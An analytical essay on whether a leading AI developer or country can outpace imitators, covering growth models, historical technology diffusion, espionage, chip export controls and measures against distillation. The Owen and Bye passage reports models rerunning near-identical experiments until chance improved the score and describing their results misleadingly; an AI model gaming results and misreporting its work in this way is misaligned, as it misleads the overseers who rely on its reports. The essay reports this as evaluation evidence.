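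Because the equations track only the gaps, they also can't easily represent a follower with strong growth of its own. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates China and the United States separately and gets a different result. The United States keeps its lead in output while AI mainly assists people. Once AI produces things independently, China may narrow the gap and under some conditions overtake, because its AI agents are growing quickly in both number and ability. That forecast depends on rapid Chinese growth continuing, but it shows that making AI more independent of human labor need not favor the leader.

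### Leads that level off

In Sytsma's equations, a lead that starts to grow through feedback normally grows forever, because the equations treat diffusion as a fixed proportion of the log gap. Feedback that outweighs diffusion at a small gap therefore also outweighs it at a large one. Sytsma notes that if catch-up became proportionally stronger as the gap widened, such a lead could settle at a very large but finite size.

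How large the lead becomes depends on the form of diffusion. In a simplified case with only a technology gap, suppose feedback adds 20 percent of the log gap each year and the follower's learning rate is 4 percent. In the Nelson–Phelps form, the follower's extra growth is 0.04(T/A − 1), where T/A is the ratio of the leader's technology to the follower's. At small gaps this is much weaker than the feedback, so the lead grows. But the ratio rises much faster than its logarithm, and the lead stops growing when the leader is about 14 times ahead, where diffusion equals the feedback. In the logistic form, diffusion can never contribute more than 4 percent a year, so the lead grows without limit.

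Benhabib and Spiegel found that the logistic form fit the history of national productivity better, which lends some support to Sytsma's more alarming result. But their evidence came mainly from countries that lacked the schooling to use foreign technology, and China has far more of the necessary skills than those countries did.

A lead can also level off if the leader has a permanent advantage in research that doesn't grow with the lead. This happens in Gan's model when the leader moves at a steady speed faster than the follower's own research. Sytsma's technology equation behaves the same way if φ doesn't fade, λx is negative and deployment has no effect. With a φ of 0.05 a year and a λx of −0.15, the log gap settles at 0.05/0.15, or 0.33, and the leader stays about 40 percent ahead.

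In Sytsma's simulations, every outside advantage fades within a few years, which rules out this outcome. A lead then either shrinks toward parity or grows without limit, except in cases exactly at the threshold. So far, the American lead over Chinese developers has looked more like a persistent gap than either of these.

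## Whether AI progress lets a leader outrun its imitators

The American lead in AI has stayed roughly steady while people did nearly all of the research, but it might not once AI does much of that work. A developer with better AI would then improve its AI faster than its rivals could, so the technology gap would widen even without users' data or extra income. This is the strongest case against convergence. In Sytsma's model it corresponds to a positive λx, and every simulated lead with a positive λx kept growing.

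### Research that speeds itself up

Better AI can do more research, but discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling its ability doubles the research it does each month. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, it takes three-quarters as long (1.5/2). After a first doubling of 6 months, the next takes 4.5 months and the one after that 3.4. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years, but a fixed stock of chips can't support unlimited improvement, so the doublings have to stop at some point. If each doubling instead requires three times as much research as the one before, the doublings take 6, 9 and 13.5 months, and progress slows even though AI does all the research.

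In the accelerating case, a follower on the same path falls more doublings behind the leader even if its lag in time never grows. A follower six months behind is one doubling behind when the leader completes its first, and nearly five doublings behind by month 22, a ratio of about 28.

Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. In a piece for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve it.

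### Where the figure of 0.5 comes from

To run the simulations, Sytsma had to put a number on this feedback. The top of the range for λx comes from multiplying four figures:

λx = θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4 = 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53, rounded down to 0.5

The 1.4 comes from Eth and Davidson (2025), who estimated that recent improvements in AI software have been equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, a growth rate of ln 2 / 0.5, or about 1.4 a year. They also suggested that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast, and Sytsma sets this multiple, m, at 4. Subtracting 1 from m gives the leader's extra speed over a follower that has not automated its research. The share of software progress that counts towards a bloc's general level of technology is s. Sytsma sets it at one half, citing estimates that better algorithms account for 40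 to 60 percent of improvements in leading AI systems.

The last factor, θ (theta), is the share of the speed-up that remains as a gap after diffusion and imitation. Sytsma assumes a quarter "for simplicity" and gives no evidence for it. If only a twentieth remained, λx would be about 0.1, and if all of it remained, λx would be 2.1. The formula therefore can't show whether self-improving AI beats diffusion, because the result depends on the value assumed for θ, and any value above zero makes λx positive.

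The result also doesn't quite fit the equation it goes into. The four figures multiply to the difference between the leader's and follower's technology growth rates, about 0.5 log units a year, so the log gap rises by 0.5 each year. But λx multiplies the gap, so a λx of 0.5 makes the gap compound. The two rates of increase are equal only when the log gap is 1. A log gap of 0.2 that rises by 0.5 a year reaches 5.2 after ten years, or a ratio of about 180. If it compounds at a rate of 0.5 instead, it reaches nearly 30, or a ratio of almost 8 trillion. Justifying a positive λx would require showing that the leader's growth advantage increases with its lead.

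### Growth that accelerates

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that AGI could let a leading economy pull further ahead, though he describes the argument as speculative. In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, an economy eight times the size of the other stays eight times its size. Davidson expects AGI to change this because a country could then spend its output on making more labor, in the form of AI and robots, which would produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

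His equation for a country's output is

Y = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is the number of years since then and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. The table takes a k of 0.01 and starting outputs of 2 and 1. Its last column adds something Davidson's equation leaves out, which is diffusion in the logistic form, adding at most 4 percentage points a year to the follower's growth.

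| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Ratio | Ratio with diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.33 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.67 | 6 | 2.0 |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 51 | 8 |

Without diffusion, the calendar lag is 50 years throughout. The follower reaches every level of output exactly 50 years after the leader did, but the leader achieves far more in its latest 50 years than in the 50 before. (The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 50, so it can describe only the approach to some limit.)

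With diffusion, the log gap changes each year by

(1 − 1/ratio) × (leader's growth rate − c)

where c is the 4 percent. The follower gains on the leader as long as the leader grows by less than 4 percent a year, and loses ground after that. It could catch up steadily for 25 years and be no safer for it. But if c rose along with the leader's growth rate and stayed above it, the gap would keep shrinking. A great deal therefore depends on whether copying speeds up as much as discovery does.

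### Whether copying speeds up too

Davidson considers diffusion the best objection to his argument, and concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world only if it made a concerted effort to block diffusion. In an exchange with Davidson about the essay, Kokotajlo argued that this conceded too much, because leaks, spying and imitation happen at a human pace. If China were advancing at 100 times the normal speed, engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to take apart a new Chinese product and make their own version, and by then the original would be obsolete.

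Davidson replied that the imitators would have AI too. Someone copying a product starts with clues, such as the product itself or a published demonstration, and he saw no reason AI would speed up inventing from scratch more than inventing from clues.

Kokotajlo and Davidson turned out to have different followers in mind. Kokotajlo agreed that copying might speed up almost a hundredfold for a country whose AI was as good as the leader's, but he was thinking of a country without such AI, or with AI from six months earlier. Davidson then estimated that in a very fast software explosion, six months might bring a millionfold increase in effective computing power. He compared this to having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much smarter. He accepted that a follower that far behind might well copy too slowly to catch up.

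In the Nelson–Phelps equation, a follower that is further behind has more to copy and so grows faster. But if AI does the copying, a follower that is further behind also has worse AI to copy with. This makes the logistic form, which limits how much diffusion can add to the follower's growth, more plausible for AI than its origins in data on schooling would suggest. The follower might avoid this problem by renting the leader's AI, but only if the leader sells it and lets customers use it for reverse engineering.

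### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson's equation treats each country as if it grew entirely on its own resources. But countries trade, so the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. If the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output, stopped trading with other countries while they kept trading with each other, the rest of the world would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

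He thinks AI could get the United States there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. That figure follows if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3. Britain is a weak precedent, since it started with a very small share and never came close to half. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

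Members of such a coalition might worry about being outgrown in turn. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or a binding commitment could prevent this, and that a government could stop its own country from splitting.

The threshold of one half of world output assumes that everyone has the same technology. If better AI made the leader's k three times everyone else's, a leader with 30 percent of world output would grow faster than a bloc with the other 70 percent (0.3 × 3 = 0.9, against 0.7). The threshold would return to one half once the others had copied the leader's technology.

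Trade also determines where growth happens. Most factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. Davidson imagines American AI systems guiding German workers in German factories to build advanced robots, which would build more robots in Germany.

A leader could try to avoid this by cutting off trade, but no country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson answers that a sudden break might cut output threefold everywhere, but a leader that started with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get trade terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

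This answer depends on both sides losing the same share of their output. If the leader starts with 60 percent of world output, and its output falls by two-thirds while everyone else's falls by half, the two sides end up with equal output. The timing of the break matters too. In Davidson's equation, a smaller economy grows more slowly, so recovering from a two-thirds loss takes twice as long as the last doubling of output before the break. That would be 20 years if the leader broke off trade in year 40 of the example, but two weeks if its output had just doubled in a week.

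Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how much power a company like ASML would have over the leader. Davidson thought it could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the follower instead. Kokotajlo expected a leader with superhuman AI to overcome that power, for example by buying the company, hacking it or paying its suppliers to work for the leader.

### A burst that ends early

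The leader's extra speed may not last. If software improvements run out, followers will reach the same limit some months later, and Davidson pointed out that they might then have years to narrow the gap while industry is still expanding. How much of its advantage the leader keeps depends on how much it builds before followers reach that limit.

Suppose the leader starts with a quarter of the world's industrial capital, and only the leader can add to its capital until its rivals' AI catches up. The table shows the leader's share of the world's industrial capital at that point.

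| Time the leader's capital takes to double | Share after a 6-month lead | Share after a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 32% | 40% |
| 6 months | 40% | 57% |
| 3 months | 57% | 84% |
| 1 month | 96% | More than 99% |

If growth depends on size, as in Davidson's equation, a leader with more than half of total capital can keep pulling away even once everyone has equally good AI, but a leader with less than half falls behind the others if they trade among themselves. To reach half during a six-month lead, the leader would have to double its capital about every 3.8 months.

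Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI, although he now thinks the better AI available at the end of a software explosion could speed up that growth. Kokotajlo expects the research and industrial expansions to overlap, so that the leader would have more than half of the relevant output by the time its rivals overcame a six-month lead. Davidson agreed that this would be enough to outgrow the world, but thought it hard to know whether capital could double in under three months so soon. Current building times support his doubt, since even the fastest-built of the largest data centers take about a year. Kokotajlo's scenario requires AI to find radically faster ways to build.

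Slow building could therefore decide the outcome here, because the halfway mark is a threshold of the kind that Sytsma's equations lack.

Even a leader that outran its imitators might not stay ahead forever. Once it reached the limits of what technology can do, its growth would stop and the others could catch up. Davidson sees one way to avoid this, by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Most of these are in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, for example. A country with 90 percent of world output that claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources could keep that share after everyone else had learned its technology.

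### Evidence from 2026

The best evidence that AI already speeds up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI probably caused most of the increase, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not. It found no clear bottleneck to further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

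So far AI mainly assists human researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If staff say they are 12 times as productive but the models improve only twice as fast, either they are overestimating their productivity or the company is short of something else, such as chips for experiments.

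A faster leader widens the gap only if its followers don't speed up as well. Suppose a follower starts eight months behind and continues at the old pace while the leader doubles its speed. A year later, the follower is behind by 20 months of progress at the old pace, but its calendar lag has risen only to 10 months. A follower that learns mainly from the leader does better because it has more to copy. But its capability gap can still more than double while its lag barely rises, as in Gan's example, so the lag is a poor warning sign in both cases.

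Anthropic's closest competitors are probably speeding up. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its internal use of AI agents, measured by the amount of text processed, had grown about 22-fold in six months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, quotes the company's warning that such figures don't by themselves measure research progress. If every leading developer gets the same boost, AI research speeds up but the time gaps between developers stay the same.

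The same point applies to Sytsma's formula. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, using METR's estimates, that AI alone makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. With m at 1.7 instead of 4 and Sytsma's other assumptions unchanged, the formula gives 0.12 instead of 0.53. The result would fall to about 0.05 if the follower's own AI made its research 1.4 times as fast, and to zero if both had the same speed-up. These figures are rough because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, not software progress as such.

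Public comparisons may miss a widening gap, because some of the acceleration is visible only in models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Anthropic also withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic evidently believes its rivals could copy at least part of what is making it faster.

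AI has performed less impressively in tests where it works alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by reusing older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both described their results misleadingly.

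*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* is compatible with METR's findings, because a tool can double the pace of a human team without being able to replace it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly reports that agents make progress when success is easy to check but cannot yet handle more open-ended research. Owen and Bye also tested models that had probably learned the method from their training data, and gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None matched the original result, which suggests that a published method and a good AI model are not yet enough to make copying easy for followers.

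These limits may not last long. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Three months earlier, a speed-up as large as the one METR found had less than a 4 percent chance under even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

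The first developer to build an AI that can do research might not be the only one to have it for long. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model's weights. Theft could close the capability gap almost immediately, but it would not provide the chips to run the stolen system on the same scale. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, a leader with five times the thief's computing power would do research about 2.2 times as fast with the same AI, and the gap would start to widen again.

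## Whether a leading state can stop diffusion

In the growth equations, the follower's learning rate is fixed, but a leading state can try to lower it. It can forbid sales, stop skilled people from leaving, hunt for spies and publish less. All of these also hurt the leader, for example by reducing its income or slowing its own research.

Benhabib and Spiegel's extension of the Nelson–Phelps equation gives a rough idea of when controls are worthwhile. The follower's level settles at c/(c + g − gᵢ) of the leader's, where c is the learning rate, g is the leader's growth rate and gᵢ is the growth the follower gets from its own research. The table starts from the earlier example and adds controls that halve the learning rate.

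| Case | g | c | gᵢ | Follower's final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 2% | 4% | 0 | 67% |
| Controls halve the learning rate | 2% | 2% | 0 | 50% |
| Controls also halve the leader's growth | 1% | 2% | 0 | 67% |
| Controls spare the leader but push the follower into research | 2% | 2% | 1% | 67% |

In the third case, the leader slows itself down and gains no relative advantage. In the fourth, one percentage point of growth from the follower's own research cancels the effect of the controls. A control widens the gap only if it slows the follower's learning by a larger proportion than it slows the leader, and only if it doesn't lead to too much new research by the follower.

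### The price of secrecy

In his essay for Forethought, Davidson argues that the United States could block diffusion only through a large, coordinated government effort, because several American companies would have advanced AI and would compete to sell it abroad. The government would have to forbid many of those sales. That would lower American income immediately in exchange for a larger share of world income later, and Chinese companies might win those customers.

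Anyone who buys a product can also study it. Customers can train their own models on the answers of an AI they rent, and some foreign buyer will always get hold of a chip or a robot to take apart. Even an announcement can reveal a lot. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a graph of how the model's scores rose with the computing power it used to answer, and Davidson thinks this made similar models much easier to build.

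Refusing to sell abroad would also waste much of what AI could do, since most of the factories and workers it could direct are in other countries. But selling AI there would let local firms learn from the work. Davidson asks whether American companies could instruct their AIs not to help customers copy the technology, but leaves the question open.

Davidson sees two ways a government might still try to stop diffusion. A small group that seized power, with obedient AIs running the government and much of the economy, could forbid the sales that spread the technology. Or the United States and its allies could agree to shut out authoritarian countries, as they have begun to do with chips. He is less sure about diffusion than about any other part of his argument.

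On the other side, Kokotajlo observes that a single company can keep secrets that a whole economy can't. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a one in 1,000 chance of passing it on each year. If 100 people know the secret, it has a 90 percent chance of lasting the year. If 5,000 people know it, the chance is less than 1 percent. Many people knew the secrets of Britain's textile industry, whereas a training method can be known to just one research team.

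Davidson's objections apply mostly once the leader starts selling access to its best model. A company that uses the model only for its own research exposes it to far fewer people but earns nothing from customers. Secrecy therefore costs the leader least early on, when AI is mainly speeding up AI research, and much more when the leader wants that income to pay for more chips.

### Britain's bans on workers and machines

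Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home for well over a century. Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. Under the Irish act of 1785, anyone who lured a textile worker abroad faced a £500 fine and a year in prison. Parliament repealed many of the restrictions in 1824 and 1825, and the last controls on machinery in 1843.

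By then the most valuable knowledge had already left Britain. Samuel Slater decided to leave Derbyshire for America after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded a maker of textile machinery, and he took his knowledge of cotton spinning to Rhode Island. Francis Cabot Lowell obtained the design of the power loom while visiting from America in 1810–11. French manufacturers sent agents to English workshops to offer high wages, then sent some of the recruits back to fetch newer machines and more workers.

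Jeremy concludes that a new technology at first had to travel with a person who understood it. In 1783, for example, someone shipped a spinning mule, then one of the most advanced machines for making yarn, to Philadelphia, where a mechanic tried to assemble it and failed. Once local mechanics had mastered the basic system, they could learn improvements from drawings and sample machines. In the 1820s, British experts disagreed about whether drawings were enough. The London engineer Henry Maudslay told Parliament that the French needed only drawings, while manufacturers from Manchester and elsewhere insisted that only a full-size machine would do.

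*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) uses the government's own records to show that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about the article, adds that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could insure themselves against discovery. It also points out that the comparison with today is imperfect, because British customs officers were much weaker than American export authorities are now and a spinning jenny was far easier to copy than a chipmaking machine. Britain's experience is a better guide to how hard it is to keep skilled people from leaving than to how hard it is to control advanced hardware.

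### Secrets that followers stole

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. The Americans had guarded the project closely at a few isolated sites, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a description of the plutonium bomb before the first test, and the first Soviet bomb followed that design closely. The Soviet Union was short of industrial capital much more than ideas. It still had to find enough uranium, build a reactor to turn it into plutonium and build a plant to extract the plutonium, so the American monopoly lasted four years despite the leak.

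East German espionage was less successful, but its effect has been measured. A database of what the country's foreign intelligence service received from informants in the West survived the collapse of the regime by luck. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) matched 189,725 items from 1970 to 1989 to the industries they concerned, then compared how much each industry received with how its productivity changed relative to the same industry in West Germany. Industries that received more stolen information became more productive relative to their West German counterparts. The same information did not predict changes in the productivity gaps between West Germany and other developed economies, which makes it less likely that the result arose because the spies targeted industries in which West Germany was slowing down.

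The published version of Glitz and Meyersson's study (2020) estimates that East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. In the earlier version, West German productivity was about 2.9 times the East German level in 1989. Combining the two figures gives a ratio of about 3.3 without espionage, so two decades of theft reduced the log gap from about 1.20 to 1.06. The earlier version also estimates that West Germany was 5.2 times as productive in electronics, and that this would have been 6.6 times without the spying.

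Most of the benefit came from a few high-quality items and went to industries that were already fairly close to the West German level, as expected if learning depends on absorptive capacity. The spying also displaced some of East Germany's own research. In *Out of Sight*, the historian Zatlin doubts that the intelligence service was as effective as its reputation suggests, and uses the career of one of its most capable agents to argue that it wasted much of its effort. One agent's career can't disprove an average across industries, but it may help explain why so much information brought such modest gains.

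East Germany had turned to espionage partly because Western countries restricted exports of advanced technology to the communist bloc. Those controls blocked some channels but encouraged another, so they didn't stop diffusion, though the gap remained very large. It is hard to know how much of that gap the controls caused, because a planned economy might have used Western technology badly even if it could have bought it freely. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary from the Barcelona School of Economics, lists this as one reason for caution in applying the result today, along with changes in how spies work.

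### Knowledge that was free to take

Britain lifted its controls on machinery exports in 1843, yet modern industry spread to hardly any countries outside the West. Japan was the exception. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, argue that Japan industrialized because its government paid to have Western technical knowledge written down in Japanese.

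A search of library catalogs in 33 languages found that 84 percent of all technical books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 were in Arabic. Japanese lacked words for much of the new technology, so Japan's government produced technical dictionaries and then funded translations on a large scale. Government employees made up 74 percent of the translators. By 1890 Japanese had more technical books than any language except English and French.

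Japan opened to free trade in 1858, but 80 percent of its exports in 1883 were still unprocessed goods such as raw materials. By 1896 the share of manufactured goods had tripled to about 60 percent. To test whether the books were responsible, Juhász and colleagues measured how closely the vocabulary of each industry's manuals matched that of British patents. Where the match was one standard deviation closer, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity 1.2 points faster. This pattern appeared in Japan only after the books became available, and on average it did not appear in countries that lacked such books.

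Japan was also building railways and reforming its banks and taxes at the time, so the translations can't fully explain its industrialization. Juhász and colleagues reply that many other countries built railways and banks without industrializing, and they describe access to technical knowledge as probably necessary but not sufficient. The case matters for controls because Britain could have done little to stop it, since how much a follower learns from a leader's published methods depends mostly on the follower.

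### Controls on chips

American controls on AI chips restrict the follower's access to hardware but do little to restrict its access to ideas. The controls began in 2022, and Nvidia quickly designed chips that fell just below the limit. Swanson and Tobin report in *Did US tech control failure spur China's AI leap?* that the government took about a year to ban these chips too, while Chinese companies stockpiled them. DeepSeek said it had trained the model behind R1 on H800s, one of the chips Nvidia designed this way. Its success is therefore weak evidence that controls fail, because the controls at the time still allowed it to buy what it needed.

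The shortage first became obvious when Chinese companies tried to serve customers. In mid-2025, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*, they could still train excellent models, but users faced slow responses, usage limits and dropped connections. This helps explain why so many Chinese developers release their weights. If DeepSeek can't get enough Nvidia chips to run its model, an American hosting company can run it instead. Hardware controls on the follower may therefore have increased the flow of know-how from the follower to everyone else.

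Chinese companies also rented access to advanced AI chips they couldn't buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of these chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes the imports to data centers built to sell computing power to China. American officials had previously advised that export rules did not cover selling computing capacity as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

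A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changed this. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. That limit is less than 1 percent of the capacity of Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia. Linked sites count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the work. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to Chinese customers.

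The same rule removed an earlier control on exporting the weights of advanced AI models (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The government had already stopped enforcing that control, so removing it changed little in practice, but it shows how fully American policy now relies on limiting hardware.

Evidence of the rule's effect so far is mainly forecasts from unnamed people. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot, which rents its computing power and prefers foreign providers, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all overseas access. Its next flagship model might then not arrive until mid-2027. If each release brings the same improvement as before, Moonshot would be improving at half its old rate and would fall another six months behind a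 steadily improving leader each year.

That is a worst case, since operators already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a license, and officials will consider each request separately. Moonshot is trying to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers for help. Other developers are less exposed because many train on both Nvidia and Chinese chips inside China, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

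The rule also hurts the leader. The Business Times reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Some customers there presumably have no ties to China.

### Controls on distillation

Measures against distillation slow the spread of know-how but don't affect the follower's capital. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 and threatened sanctions, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. Moonshot attributed the model's performance to its own design changes. In September, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with its models, including more than 151 million that it attributed to Alibaba. Anthropic has an interest in the dispute, and its counts measure attempts to copy its models, not how much capability others gained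 from them.

There is better evidence that defenses delay followers. The Business Times' sources said that safeguards against distillation had slowed Moonshot and helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model. But followers also found substitutes. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Z.ai had abandoned an attempt to copy hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's best-defended model, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Moonshot reportedly began distilling models from Google and Meta instead.

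A developer that protects only its newest model therefore gains at most the time between that model and the best unprotected one. If four leading companies have similar models and three protect them, followers can learn from the fourth. This is Davidson's coordination problem on a small scale. Open-weight models make it worse because their developers can't monitor or block anyone who has downloaded them.

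Gan's model of a leader and a follower suggests that limiting diffusion should matter more than limiting the follower's computing power. In the earlier example, the follower stays six steps behind by gaining 0.2 steps a month from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. Under Gan's rule that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, halving the follower's computing power would cut its own research to 0.14 steps a month, and the gap would settle at 6.4 steps. Halving the rate of diffusion instead would double the gap to 12 steps.

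By this arithmetic, the follower would be only seven steps behind even if it lost nine-tenths of its chips. Moonshot expects that its releases might take twice as long, which is hard to reconcile with such a small effect. The most likely explanation is that copying needs chips too, because a developer has to train its own model on the answers it has collected and run experiments to get a published method working. If so, chip controls also reduce the follower's absorptive capacity, and the calculation understates their effect because it assumes that diffusion needs no chips.

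The analyst Kyle Chan told VOA that measures against distillation hurt post-training and so delay intermediate releases in the near term, while limits on computing power hurt the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. A follower facing both would have trouble offsetting weakness in one stage with strength in the other.

### China's own controls

China trails in capability but leads in open-weight models, so it also has know-how to protect. In July 2026 Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its models as retaliation against the United States, according to The Standard's *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts*. Such limits would slow the spread of Chinese know-how abroad but would not affect what China learns from the United States.

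They also could not undo earlier releases. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio warned at a Chinese AI forum that releasing open weights is irreversible, so foreigners could keep using and studying the models they had already downloaded. Beijing could go further and stop developers from releasing the weights of their best future models. The Standard quotes Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, as saying that this is plausible but that the bar for it is high.

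### Whether controls make followers stronger

Critics of export controls argue that a follower cut off from the best technology learns to do without it. Swanson and Tobin wrote in early 2025 that American restrictions appeared to have pushed Chinese researchers to do more with less. In a newer example, Z.ai released GLM-5.4 while its flagship model was delayed. GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Z.ai says it performs like models three or four times that size.

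This is the fourth case in the table, in which the follower's research cancels the effect of the controls. This requires the follower to find methods it would not otherwise have looked for, and the leader to be slow to adopt them. The second condition is doubtful in AI, because Chinese developers publish many of their methods, and an American company with five times the chips can use them to train a larger model or run more experiments. Greater efficiency may let the follower reach a particular capability sooner without narrowing the gap with the leader.

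East Germany's experience is also evidence against the critics, since espionage there displaced research during the embargo. A follower that can still steal or copy technology may respond to controls by stealing or copying more. Hardware controls are more likely to provoke research if the leader also closes the channels for copying.

The argument is stronger for chips. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its processors, and every customer Nvidia loses in China gives Huawei more income and experience. Huawei can't come close to filling the gap at present. Even in 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 100 times as much new computing power as Huawei. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the level of the leading Western developers.

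Chan expects the performance gap to widen in the near term and China to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later. The same restriction could cause both effects, so its value to the leader depends on when the competition is decided. A leader that expects the next two or three years to be decisive might accept a more self-sufficient rival afterward. If the competition lasts for decades, the leader may have given up its influence over the follower's chip supply in exchange for a fairly short delay.

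## Whether competing AI companies converge

A company trying to stay ahead of a rival in the same city can't use export controls or stop its employees from leaving. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Some employees leave to start a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did at OpenAI. Money also moves freely between rivals. Google competes with Anthropic but owns part of it and sells it computing power. A company that has fallen behind can buy expertise, as Meta did in 2025 when it paid about $14 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive to run Meta's own AI work.

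A company that falls behind can also close or sell itself, which countries hardly ever do. These exits can look like convergence. If five companies score 60, 58, 55, 30 and 20 on a test, the leader's rivals are on average 19 points behind. If the last two companies then close, the average gap falls to 3.5 points, although no company has caught up.

A state can pay for a secret program with taxes, but a company has to earn revenue or convince investors that it soon will. Selling access to its best model exposes the model to distillation.

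### Whether a laggard keeps trying

In the 1980s, the economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers modeled research as a race for a single prize, in which a firm that falls behind may give up. For example, two firms might each have to spend another $3 billion to pursue a prize worth $10 billion. At even odds, each firm's expected winnings are $5 billion, so both continue. If one gets far enough ahead to cut the other's chance to 20 percent, the laggard's expected winnings fall to $2 billion, which is less than it must spend, so it should quit. The leader can then slow down. A modest early lead can therefore decide such a race even if it doesn't speed up the leader's research.

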